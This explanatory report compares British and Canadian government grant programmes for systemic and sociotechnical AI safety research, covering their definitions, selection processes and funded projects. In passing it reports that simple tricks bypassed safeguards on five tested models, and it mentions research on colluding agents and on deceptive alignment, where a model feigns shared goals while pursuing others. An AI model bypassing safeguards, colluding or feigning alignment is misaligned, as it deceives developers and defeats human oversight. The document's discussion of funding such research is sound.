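# Government grants for systemic AI safety research in the United Kingdom and Canada

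## The two institutes and their grant programmes

The AI Security Institute (AISI) in the United Kingdom and the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) are government bodies that study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Each of them also pays researchers outside government to do part of the work. AISI awarded 20 Systemic Safety Grants in 2025, for projects on how hospitals, courts, workplaces and other parts of society can take up AI without coming to harm. CAISI funds its outside projects through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity in Toronto, which announced its first awards in June 2025. (The United States has a separate body with the initials CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

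Both programmes have modest budgets. Britain set aside up to £8.5 million and Canada C$27 million (about £15 million at the late-2024 exchange rate).

### From Bletchley to Seoul

In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The resulting declaration concerned frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the country's industry ministry, summarised the dangers in its *Question Period Note* (2024), a briefing for a minister answering questions in Parliament. Bad actors might use such models to spread disinformation, break into computer systems or make biological weapons. Developers might also fail to keep the models to human objectives as their abilities grew unpredictably.

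The ministry argued for a public institute in its 2025 *Question Period Note*. It said that nobody fully understands what AI systems can do and that their capabilities keep changing, so governments need to understand the risks better before they can reduce them.

Britain set up its institute in the run-up to the Bletchley summit, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*, and backed it with £100 million of public money, according to Research Professional News. The United States, Japan and Singapore followed with institutes of their own. The UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* reports that ten countries and the European Union agreed to link such institutes at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Canada was among the network's founding members. It had promised an institute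 in its 2024 budget, and Britain announced a partnership with CAISI in May, six months before CAISI opened.

### Why a testing body pays outsiders

AISI began as a laboratory for testing models and remains one. Just before the Seoul summit, it published its first results, on five publicly available language models. Computer Weekly reported that none could carry out complex, lengthy tasks without human oversight, and that simple tricks could bypass the safeguards on all five. Several answered chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctorates.

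Results like these describe how a model behaves in tests, but they are much less informative about what happens when a hospital or a bank comes to depend on it. In *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), the guidance published with the Seoul announcement, the AI Safety Institute conceded that it had so far concentrated on models, and argued that the risk to people also depends on the systems and infrastructure in which models operate. It called work on those systems and infrastructure systemic AI safety.

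Two examples show how systemic safety research differs from model testing. If fake images are spreading online, a model tester would check whether an image generator refuses to make them. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* instead invited ideas for stopping the images on the platforms that carry them, whichever model produced them. The AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* gave the example of cyber-attacks. The institute's existing tests measured how much help a model could give an attacker, while the new research would study how vulnerable critical infrastructure was to the attack and how to make it less so, perhaps with the help of frontier models. The paper also raised the prospect of many AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as operating software or sending messages with limited human supervision,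 interacting with one another outside the laboratory.

Model testers cannot easily do this work alone, because a researcher has to know schools or clinics to know what could go wrong with AI in them. The institute acknowledged that such research needs an understanding of the human and social side of each sector as well as the technical one. The eventual grant holders included a maritime company and the science centre of the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety in Britain. AISI expected much wider adoption of AI within two to five years and wanted a community of researchers in place first.

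Ministers also wanted economic growth. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary when applications opened, said "My focus is on speeding up the adoption of AI across the country", and presented the grants as a way to win the public trust that adoption would need. Safety and adoption mostly support each other here, since people avoid tools they distrust, but they would conflict if a funded team found that a sector should delay adopting AI. None of AISI's three goals for the first phase (understanding the risks in key sectors, building a research community and finding promising remedies) covers that case.

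### The British programme

Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, announced grants worth up to £8.5 million in Seoul on 22 May 2024. Shahar Avin, a researcher on secondment from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was to lead the programme with Christopher Summerfield, a research director at AISI. From the start, AISI planned to make about 20 exploratory awards and then invite bids for larger projects. Researchers from any field could apply if they worked in the UK and a university, business, charity or public body could receive the money for them.

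A general election came between the announcement and the first call, so the new Labour government supplied the details of a scheme that a Conservative minister had promised, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. Labour opened the call on 15 October 2024 with a first phase worth £4 million, and kept the other £4.5 million for later phases. Applicants had until 26 November to request up to £200,000 each, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. The first phase could fund exactly twenty awards of that size.

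These were seed grants, small, short awards meant to show whether an idea deserves larger funding. C2D3's *AI Safety Institute*, a notice from the University of Cambridge's data science centre to researchers, gave the term as 12 months and mentioned "more substantial awards" in future rounds. A year is a short time to hire staff, get access to a hospital or regulator, collect data and publish.

AISI had no experience of running a large grant competition, so it took on partners that had. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) funds much of Britain's university research in those fields, and Innovate UK supports research and development in companies. Both belong to UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder. In May, ministers had also named the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, as a partner, but their October announcement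 mentioned only EPSRC and Innovate UK. Three Turing researchers later won one of the grants.

EPSRC and Innovate UK ran the assessment, according to *Strengthening AI resilience* by the AI Security Institute (AISI). Over 150 outside reviewers cut more than 300 applications to 82. An expert panel chaired by Siân John, an EPSRC member and the chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, judged those on merit and potential impact. AISI, a government body with its own priorities, then made the final selection, and fewer than one applicant in fifteen got a grant.

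### The Canadian programme

Britain built a laboratory and later added grants, whereas Canada planned from the start to pay others to do the research. François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister, launched CAISI on 12 November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) describes a small office inside the industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, that oversees the research agenda and deals with foreign partners. The research runs on two tracks.

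- On the investigator-led track, researchers propose their own projects and CIFAR funds them with federal money.
- On the government-directed track, the National Research Council, the federal government's own research organisation, carries out projects that ministers want, for example on cybersecurity, or that CAISI shares with institutes abroad.

In its 2025 briefing, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada counted 13 projects on the government-directed track, including work on detecting deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), robot safety and the risks of autonomous agents.

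A single agreement funds the investigator-led track. The federal register of grants and contributions records C$27 million from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada to CIFAR for the period from 8 November 2024 to 31 March 2029, a little over half of CAISI's original budget. The money is a contribution, a form of federal funding that comes with conditions and that the recipient must account for. The ministry expects new knowledge and skills, trained specialists who stay in the field, research that policymakers can use, and collaboration between universities, companies and public bodies, but it set no target for the number of projects.

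CIFAR named the programme's two co-directors on 12 December 2024. Brooks (2024), in *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program*, described Papernot as a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who works on the privacy and security of machine learning, and Régis as a law professor at the Université de Montréal who works on AI governance, health care and human rights. Their backgrounds fit the programme, which CIFAR describes as covering both the technical and the social side of AI safety.

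The Canadian programme has a research council. *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* (Brooks, 2025) named its members on 3 February 2025. They come from CIFAR, the National Research Council, Canada's three national AI institutes and other partners. CIFAR first described the council as making funding decisions and later as advising CIFAR on how to run the programme. Under either description, CIFAR and its academics decide on a given project, whereas in Britain AISI decided.

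The first call was already open by then. In *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, Lowey (2025) reported from a CIFAR webinar that Catalyst Grants would typically provide C$100,000 for up to a year. Solution Networks, for teams working on longer problems, could receive up to C$700,000 over two or three years. A Catalyst Grant was worth much less than a British seed grant, while a Solution Network could receive rather more.

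Régis said there were no easy solutions to the gap between these sums and the billions that companies spend on building AI, and argued that it would only grow without independent public research.

CAISI funds research and informs policy, but it has no regulatory authority and cannot make anyone act on its researchers' findings. The government launched it as part of a larger plan that included a proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. That bill died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament, two months after CAISI opened and before CIFAR had awarded any grants.

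### Calls and awards, 2024 to 2025

| Date | Country | Event | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2024 | UK | Ministers announce the Systemic Safety Grants in Seoul | Up to £8.5 million in all | UK government |
| 15 October 2024 | UK | First call opens (closes 26 November) | £4 million; up to £200,000 each | UK government |
| 8 November 2024 | Canada | Agreement with CIFAR begins | C$27 million to March 2029 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
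| 27 February 2025 | Canada | First Catalyst Grant call closes | Typically C$100,000 each | Lowey |
| 2025, after 14 February | UK | AISI announces 20 seed grants | Up to £200,000 each | AI Security Institute |
| 4 June 2025 | Canada | CIFAR announces ten Catalyst Grants | Typically C$100,000 each | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada; Brooks |
| 19 November 2025 | Canada | CIFAR announces two Solution Networks | Up to C$700,000 each | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada; Brooks |

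### A new name and a new ministry

On 14 February 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, keeping its initials. The first call for grant proposals had closed by then, but the winners had not yet been announced. The grants kept the word "safety" in their title.

AISI is part of central government, so prime ministers can move it between departments. During the grant call it was in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Andy Burnham abolished that department within days of becoming prime minister in July 2026. The government moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). In September, Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that AISI would belong to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

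That puts it close to power, though Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, warned that AI policy as a whole is now spread so thinly across departments that perhaps nobody is in charge of it. AISI kept testing regardless, and by October it was evaluating the latest generation of models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

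The move matters more for the grants because science policy went to the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Another round run with the research councils, as in 2024, would probably need approval from two departments instead of one. CAISI has stayed inside Canada's industry ministry, and in June 2026 the federal government pledged it C$50 million in a new AI strategy, according to *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026).

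## What the UK meant by systemic AI safety, and whom it funded

*Systemic AI Safety Grants*, UK Research and Innovation's (UKRI's) question-and-answer sheet for applicants, describes systemic AI safety as trying to protect societies and their key infrastructure from the present and future risks of deploying AI. AISI contrasted this with the work it already did on model safety, which tries to make the models themselves safer, for instance by testing them for harmful abilities and adding technical safeguards.

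The UK AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* used misinformation to show applicants which research was in scope. If a chatbot often gets facts wrong, looking for a better way to fine-tune the model, which means training it further so that more of its answers are true, was out of scope. But it was in scope to leave the chatbot unchanged and study how people can come to trust legitimate digital content while AI output stays unreliable.

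Whether a project qualifies therefore depends on what the researcher proposes to change, not on how serious the harm is or what caused it. The work on trust would qualify whether a false rumour started with a criminal, a careless user or a faulty chatbot.

AISI's other descriptions of the field are looser. UKRI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme*, an appeal for volunteer reviewers, added the aim of enabling AI's benefits, which fits the ministers' interest in adoption. In 2025, after the projects had started, the UK AI Security Institute's list of the programme's objectives included new methods to ensure that AI systems operate safely and predictably at scale. That objective is so broad that a team fine-tuning a chatbot could claim to meet it.

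### The next two to five years

The call was for research on how frontier AI could expose weaknesses in society over the following two to five years. Teams could study those weaknesses, gather data on how to deal with them, or propose and test remedies. The UK AI Security Institute thought it likely that adoption would grow, that models would increasingly act on users' behalf and interact with one another, that their audio and video would improve, and that they would adapt to each user's tastes and beliefs. It was less interested in highly advanced capabilities that might take much longer to arrive.

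The period runs from late 2026 to late 2029, counting from when the call opened in October 2024. A twelve-month grant that began in 2025 would end around the start of the period, so the teams had to study one generation of AI and draw conclusions about later ones. This is a handicap for a project that measures what current models do. It matters less for a project on how hospitals report accidents, because a good reporting system can outlast any particular model.

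AISI suggested five problems that cut across sectors.

- **Monitoring.** Which parts of society will AI affect most, and how can people who spot a risk get word to those able to act on it? AISI suggested borrowing simulations and stress tests from climate science, epidemiology and finance.
- **Markets.** How could insurers price both the ongoing harms that fall on particular communities and rare catastrophes?
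- **Infrastructure for AI agents.** Could agents carry identifiers and leave activity logs, and could researchers test whether agents collude?
- **Governance tools.** What would help the people responsible for a risk to respond to it, for example an algorithm that acts as a circuit-breaker?
- **Reliance.** How much dependence on AI is acceptable, given how critical the task is and how easily something else could replace the model? Relying on AI too little was part of the problem as well.

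It also listed problems in ten areas of the economy and public life, from education to food, water and energy. Several concern many things failing together. Trading tools might collude without any human intending it, AI systems might fail across several kinds of transport at once, and emergency services might lose their AI tools during a crisis. An error that occurs in every clinic at once is much worse than the same error in one clinic, and a laboratory test of a single model would not measure the difference.

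The most detailed example was chatbots that give legal and medical advice. AISI wrote that researchers had tested how well models answer legal and medical questions but had little data on how people use the answers. Public bodies did not know how widely people used chatbots for such advice, and they had no standard measure of appropriate reliance and no scenarios for how heavy use would affect the legal and medical sectors.

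### Where the idea came from

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) borrowed most of this from others. Its paper opening the call cited eight works, and three of them are enough to explain the programme.

The oldest of the three comes from safety engineering. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies to AI seven lessons from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer in the study of accidents in systems that software partly controls. The first is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Dobbe's example is software that predicts crime. Engineers can adjust such a model until its predictions look unbiased. But if the police who use it already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, they will keep making more arrests there, and training the next model on those arrests may bring the bias back.

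Dobbe also described what anyone in control of a hazardous process needs: a goal that includes safety limits, the power to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. He applied this list to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud and used a risk-classification system in the process. Some families lost their homes. The system used illegitimate inputs, took no account of what an accusation does to a family, and had no safeguards for when it was wrong. A more accurate classifier would presumably have flagged fewer innocent people, but those it did flag would still have lacked a proper way to object.

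*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) applied this way of thinking to chatbots and image generators. ("Sociotechnical" means concerning technology together with the people, institutions and rules around it.) The paper, whose authors all worked at Google DeepMind, proposed evaluating AI in three layers and illustrated them with misinformation, so AISI may have taken its own example from it. At the capability layer, an evaluator measures how often a system produces falsehoods. At the human interaction layer, the evaluator finds out whether people believe them, which depends on who is using the system and whether the product labels its output clearly. At the systemic impact layer, the evaluator looks for wider effects such as a loss of trust in shared media. These effects depend partly on whether a society has fact-checkers and other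 sources of authority.

Weidinger and colleagues mapped the evaluations they knew of in October 2023 and found that most were at the capability layer, with few at the human interaction or systemic impact layers. That gap was a reasonable argument for public funding. AISI's misinformation test excludes work to improve the capability layer and includes work on systemic impact, but does not address human interaction. A study of whether people notice a chatbot's mistakes would not change the model, so it qualifies under the test's literal wording.

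Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) drew the line more sharply in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, published in the same month as the Seoul announcement. They describe a chain in which a developer builds an AI capability, the capability spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Interventions at the first two steps modify the capability or its spread. They call interventions at the later steps adaptation, which takes as given what AI can do and who has it. They compare the two kinds of intervention to climate policy, where governments both cut emissions and prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

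The paper's running example is a criminal who uses a language model to write deceptive emails to a company's staff and steal its secrets. For avoidance, the company can make its staff's names and contact details harder to find. For defence, it can train staff to recognise such emails and let very few people see the most sensitive files. For remedy, it can keep some misleading documents on its servers, so that the stolen material is worth less. The company can take all of these measures without the cooperation of the model's developer.

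That independence matters more as the number of developers grows. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, another company said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of that. Some developers will release models without safeguards, and small teams can cheaply remove the safeguards from a model once they have its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

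It is less clear what society should adapt towards. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, a later attempt to measure resilience to AI that draws on Bernardi and colleagues, points to a tension between preserving a system as it is and changing it. A school that gives up take-home essays because of chatbots has adapted but also lost something. AISI's phrase "safeguard societies" does not specify whether a grant holder should aim for preservation or change.

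### Two other meanings of "systemic risk"

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also uses the term "systemic risk", but applies it to models. It covers general-purpose models with especially high capabilities whose effects could spread widely through the EU, and the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The model's developer must then evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. AISI would class most of these duties as model safety. Its programme would cover a hospital's dependence on a weak, cheap model, but the Act's rules on systemic risk would not apply to that model.

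The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term for a type of harm, the effects of widespread AI use on jobs and human autonomy, and deals with misuse and malfunction separately. It also treats society's resilience as a way of managing all types of risk, which is closer to AISI's programme. Disinformation during a riot would be misuse under the report's scheme, but AISI funded a project on it as systemic safety because the remedies lie outside the model. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) criticised the previous year's edition from the standpoint of system safety.

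### From 300 applications to 20 awards

UKRI asked its volunteer reviewers to read the applications between 28 November and 5 December 2024, starting two days after the call closed. There were about two applications per reviewer, so if each application had been read three times, each reviewer would have had about six to read in eight days.

At most 27 per cent of the applications passed the first stage, and AISI funded 24 per cent of the 82 that reached Siân John's panel, so the two stages were about equally selective.

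UKRI had warned applicants that it might use partial randomisation to draw up the shortlist. Funders who do this usually have reviewers pick out the clearly strong and clearly weak proposals, then draw lots among the rest, because they think reviewers cannot reliably rank middling proposals. With 300 proposals and a week to read them, a lottery would have been defensible. The AI Security Institute later credited the shortlist to the reviewers and mentioned no lottery.

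AISI was to choose the winners based on the panel's recommendations and the programme's objectives, so they were not necessarily the panel's top 20. Each person could lead only one application. Up to 30 per cent of a grant could go to partners abroad, which allowed McGill University and the research institute Mila in Montreal, and Queensland University of Technology in Australia, to take part.

### Who got the money

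The AI Security Institute's list of winners gives each project's leads, organisations and title, but not the leads' departments. The table sorts the projects by the type of organisation that employs the first-named lead and by the main object of study in the title. A project counts as being about AI systems if its title is mainly about a model, a group of agents, or the data or computing behind them. It counts as being about a setting if its title is mainly about a workplace, a profession, a public service, the public or a way of handling incidents.

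| Rule | Group | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation of first-named lead | University | 17 |
| | National research institute (the Alan Turing Institute) | 1 |
| | Company (Newton's Tree) | 1 |
| | Regulator's science centre (Health and Safety Executive) | 1 |
| Main object in the title | AI systems | 9 |
| | A setting | 9 |
| | Unclear from the title | 2 |

Universities lead most of the projects, although businesses and civil society groups could also apply. Oxford leads three projects, and Edinburgh and King's College London lead two each. Only seven of the 20 teams name more than one organisation. No union or campaign group leads a project, although one team planned training on AI risks for union members.

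Judging by the titles, computer scientists and engineers probably lead most of the university projects, but a lead's discipline is a poor guide to a project's subject. Brian Sheil's project on AI in the public sector sounds like social science. According to the University of Cambridge's *Advancing ethically informed socio-technical safety of AI systems in the public sector*, Sheil works at a centre for construction engineering, and the team also draws on centres for smart infrastructure and for the future of intelligence.

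Nine of the titles are about AI systems, although AISI had set out to fund something else. Three of these concern agents that compete or cooperate with one another, which AISI had treated as a systemic matter from the start. The other six are less clearly systemic, and include a project on certifying agents that operate computers and another on confidential computing for AI. A title is weak evidence of what a team does, but one of the six projects has a fuller public description.

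### The Parity Model

Nick Hawes, a robotics expert, and Ruth Chang, a philosopher who holds Oxford's chair of jurisprudence, won their grant for "AI and Hard Choices: The Parity Model". Chang studies choices in which neither option seems better.

Suppose someone could become either a commercial lawyer or a philosopher and cannot call either career better. Philosophers commonly use the small-improvement argument to show that this doesn't make the careers equally good. If they were exactly equal, any small gain on one side, such as an extra £500 a year for the lawyer, would make that career the better choice. But most people who were torn before would still be torn, so the careers were not equal.

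The same argument in symbols starts with two options, A and B, and a slightly better version of A called A+. If A and B are equal, then A+ must be better than B. But A+ is not better than B, so A and B are not equal.

Chang concludes that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal. Other philosophers accept the example but explain it differently. They suggest that the chooser may not know enough, that the options may not be comparable, or that "better" may be too vague to give an answer. The case for building parity, rather than one of the other explanations, into machines depends on Chang being right, but a machine that stopped and asked for help might be useful under any of the four explanations.

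Many AI systems choose by scoring each option and taking the one with the highest score. Either two scores are equal or one is larger, so scores cannot represent parity. A recruitment program that scores two candidates at 81 and 79 will pick the first, though a hiring committee might have found them on a par, with one stronger in experience and the other in imagination. Flagging narrow gaps would not solve this, because the size of the gap depends on weights that somebody chose. With more weight on experience, the gap might have been 20 points.

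In *The Parity Model*, Oxford's Faculty of Law described a one-year project that would use simplified "toy" models. The team included a logician, an engineer from Dyson and a researcher from Google DeepMind. In the part on recruitment, the program would identify hard choices and refer them to the hiring committee. The committee would say which values mattered most in each case, and its answer would shape both the decision and the algorithm's later behaviour.

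The other strand was an app built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. A user would type in a choice, and the app would judge whether it was hard and go through the values at stake. It would then ask what the user was prepared to commit to. Commitment matters in Chang's theory because it can create a new reason when the others don't settle the choice. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she said that someone who commits to philosophy gains a reason to be a philosopher, and that a machine cannot do this for them.

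A search by the project's title and its leads' names found no published paper that credits the grant, so these remain plans. Chang's chapter *Human in the Loop!* also discusses machines that recognise hard choices, but there is no sign that it came out of the grant.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, agrees that AI agents built as optimisers cannot identify choices of this kind, but objects that stopping to ask a human is not enough in many settings. A hiring committee that fills three posts a year can easily answer a few questions, but an agent that makes thousands of purchases a day would either stop constantly or learn to ask less often.

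By AISI's own misinformation test, the core of Chang's project is work on models rather than systemic safety. Making a program recognise parity changes the program, just as giving a chatbot better facts changes the chatbot. AISI itself summarised the project's theme as "fundamental improvements to AI decision theory". Chang told the law faculty that "we need to change AI at the design level" because regulation cannot do the job alone, and she described the remedy to Cherwell as a fundamental and expensive rewiring of how the models work.

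On the other side of the argument, the recruitment strand would change a hiring procedure in which a committee and software share the decision, and that procedure fails if the committee approves everything without scrutiny. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) had already taken up Chang's idea in a similar way. It treats the question of which values should count as a political one for the people affected by a system to argue out, not one that a better formula is likely to answer. The app fits AISI's definition more easily, since it could run on an existing language model and would help people decide for themselves.

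Even so, AISI seems to have funded a model-safety project with a systemic strand. Bernardi and colleagues ask what would help if AI's capabilities stayed as they are. The app might help in that case, but the decision algorithm, the project's main research idea, would not.

### Should the line be firm?

Excluding model research from the fund protected the neglected systemic work. Companies already have strong reasons to improve their models, and AISI was already testing them. A fund open to both kinds of research would probably have filled up with model research, because many more people know how to do it. Applicants and reviewers could also apply the rule quickly. Most importantly, it favoured remedies that still work when a developer is careless, hostile or abroad.

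Many good remedies are hard to classify because they count both as adaptation and as safeguards that depend on developers. Content provenance, which means attaching to an image or video a record of where it came from, is an obvious way to build trust in legitimate content, so it should pass AISI's test. Bernardi and colleagues list it as a defence against election manipulation, which is adaptation, but they also list provenance tags among the safeguards that a developer can build into a model's release, which is not. Some of AISI's own suggestions also fit both categories. For example, identifiers and activity logs for agents would need the agents' developers to cooperate.

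Weidinger and colleagues say that the boundaries between their layers are gradual. For example, when testers attack a model to make it misbehave, they measure its capability and also learn how much effort a malicious user would need.

Dobbe's objection goes further, because he thinks safety does not belong to any one part of a system. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. Investigators found that the car could not recognise the lorry and that its design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe concludes that both faults needed correcting, the first with better vision or tighter limits on where the car relies on it, and the second with conditions that keep the driver engaged. If one funder had paid only for work on the vision system and another only for the study of drivers, both could have finished without anyone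 studying how the two faults combined.

So the line is reasonable for dividing a budget but poor for judging a project. It might be better to judge a project by who would have to act on its results. A hospital can change its own reporting rules, and a court can decide what evidence it accepts. In the Parity Model's recruitment case, a committee could decide tomorrow to look again at candidates who seem hard to rank, but only the software's maker can make the program stop and request input.

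## What Canada meant by AI safety, and whom it funded

Canada has no counterpart to the British programme for systemic AI safety. CIFAR funds research on the inner workings of language models and on Indigenous governance from the same C$27 million, and describes all of it as AI safety.

CIFAR gave the fullest definition in *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety*, a call for proposals that opened in October 2025. It described AI safety as a broad field with technical and sociotechnical sides, with an emphasis on reducing the risks of frontier models and on their social, political, ethical, legal and economic implications. CIFAR started from the source of the danger, whereas AISI had started from the societies and infrastructure it wanted to protect.

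Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the ministry behind CAISI, has a shorter list of dangers. Its *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* mentions impersonation and fraud using AI-generated content, and AI systems that may be dangerous or hinder human oversight. Like CIFAR's definition, this list includes both harms to society and faults in a model.

CIFAR's vocabulary has also changed. In late 2024, while it was still recruiting its research council, CIFAR wrote of "technical and social-impact challenges", treating them as two kinds of problem. A little over a year later, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) listed biased algorithms, deepfakes, cyberattacks, unreliable answers and the loss of human control over autonomous systems, and called all of them sociotechnical. This is reasonable, since all of these problems involve people and institutions,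 and Dobbe would probably agree. But a term that covers the whole field doesn't help in deciding which proposals belong in a particular call.

### Questions borrowed from a report

The programme took its first questions from Yoshua Bengio's *International AI Safety Report*. The January 2025 edition ran to 298 pages and had input from 96 researchers and officials. *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech's risks* (Hemmadi, 2025), published the same day, reported that Papernot wanted the Canadian programme to answer some of the report's questions. CIFAR was still referring applicants to that edition in October 2025.

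Borrowing the report's list of problems saved the new programme from writing its own and gave applicants a long public list to choose from. But it also meant that Canada took its agenda from a document that Dobbe criticised for its treatment of system safety. Bengio later won one of the first ten grants. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because the report is so broad that almost any AI safety project answers one of its questions, and such overlaps are hard to avoid in a field as small as Canada's.

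Bengio's team made no specific recommendations, so the two directors had to decide which risks came first. Lowey reported from the February 2025 webinar that the programme would begin with known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, misinformation, loss of privacy and discrimination. The possibility that AI much more intelligent than people might threaten humanity's survival would come later, if at all. Papernot gave two examples of the directors' priorities. Developers increasingly train models on text and images that other models produced, and nobody understands the effects well. Existing privacy technology also can't fully protect health records from general-purpose AI, which matters a good deal in a country with a public health system.

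The directors also ruled out research on AI's environmental effects, such as its energy use, to save money and keep the programme focused. According to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*, environmental damage is among the risks in the international report, so the directors were excluding part of their own guide to the risks. With C$27 million to spend, they had to leave something out. But it is hard to see why data centres' electricity use should count as less of a societal effect than AI's effect on jobs, which CIFAR included in its October call.

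The priority on near-term risks was loose from the start. Lowey wrote that the programme would focus on them "initially", and CIFAR's early description of it had promised work on both short- and long-term risks. Within a year CIFAR was funding research on deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model appears to share its developer's goals while pursuing others. Deceptive alignment is central to many arguments that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

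Both directors presented safety as necessary for wide use of AI, much as British ministers had. "There will be no adoption if people don't think AI is safe to use," Régis said. This argument was politically useful by the time the first grants came out. CKPG Today's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* (2025) reported that the Liberal government planned to prioritize AI's economic potential as it prepared to host the G7 summit.

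### The October 2025 call

In October 2025 CIFAR opened a funding round that required the primary investigator to have expertise in the social sciences or humanities. CIFAR's examples were sociology, political science, economics, history, philosophy, law, media studies, and science and technology studies. Each application could have one or two principal investigators, all with faculty posts at Canadian universities. CIFAR strongly encouraged applicants to work with computer scientists, and offered to introduce them to some, but did not require it.

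Each Catalyst Project, as CIFAR now called these awards, could receive up to C$70,000 a year for up to two years. The yearly maximum was about £39,000 at the late-2024 exchange rate, around a fifth of the largest British seed grant. Newton's Tree, a company, and the Health and Safety Executive's science centre both lead British projects, but neither could have led a Canadian one, because project leads had to hold a faculty post.

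CIFAR's questions were much more open than those of AISI, which had supplied a definition and a test for applying it. CIFAR asked what regulators of AI could learn from nuclear power, aviation, biotechnology and finance, and what it means to align a model with human values when those values differ between cultures. It also asked how to define safety and risk from the standpoint of society, and was willing to fund scholars to examine the history and rhetoric of the idea of safety or to challenge its definition.

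CIFAR also told social scientists and humanists that they had a role in designing AI architectures, benchmarks (standard tests) and training strategies. By contrast, AISI's example of an out-of-scope project was a training strategy, namely better fine-tuning to make a chatbot more truthful.

The research council and outside experts were to score the proposals with these weights.

| Criterion | Weight |
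|---|---|
| Potential societal impact | 35% |
| Originality and significance | 25% |
| Research excellence of the applicants | 15% |
| Feasibility | 15% |
| Multidisciplinarity of the team | 10% |

The low weight on past excellence helped people who were new to the subject, which suited a call meant to build a community. The high weight on impact is riskier, because impact is the hardest quality for reviewers to judge in advance. A historian's study of aviation safety might change a regulator's mind or have no effect, and reviewers would struggle to predict which from a seven-page proposal.

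Multidisciplinarity had little effect on an application's overall score. If a sociologist working alone got 2 out of 10 for it and a sociologist working with a computer scientist got 10, the pair would lead by 0.8 of a point on the overall ten-point scale. The lone sociologist could make that up with an impact score about 2.3 points higher. But the requirement about the lead's expertise was a condition of entry, so no score could make up for failing to meet it.

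### Twenty-four awards

CIFAR had made 24 awards by the end of March 2026, in four sets. The first set was ten Catalyst Grants, each of which could support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). CIFAR originally planned for up to six, according to Hemmadi. In November 2025, CIFAR set up two Solution Networks, whose teams must build and deploy a remedy. One network works on AI-generated material in court and the other on AI systems that misread Nigerian Pidgin (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*).

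By August 2025 CIFAR had also joined the Alignment Project, an international fund led by AISI for research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. In February 2026 CIFAR announced awards to four Canadian teams through the project, which can run for a second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). In March it announced eight winners from the October call, two more than it had expected to fund. Their total funding averages more than C$125,000 per project (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*), so most teams probably got close to the maximum.

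The sets are hard to compare by the department of each project's first-named lead, because CIFAR's announcements give universities but seldom departments. Departments can also mislead. The University of Waterloo's *Computer science professors receive new CIFAR grants to address AI safety* includes Maura Grossman, a co-director of the courts network, who also has a post at a law school.

The table also shows whether CIFAR's announcement describes the first-named lead as a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a federally funded research appointment that CIFAR runs with Canada's three national AI institutes. It also classifies each project as mainly about AI systems or mainly about a setting, using the previous section's rule but applying it to CIFAR's longer descriptions instead of titles.

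| Announced | Awards | Each worth | Led by an AI Chair | Mainly about AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
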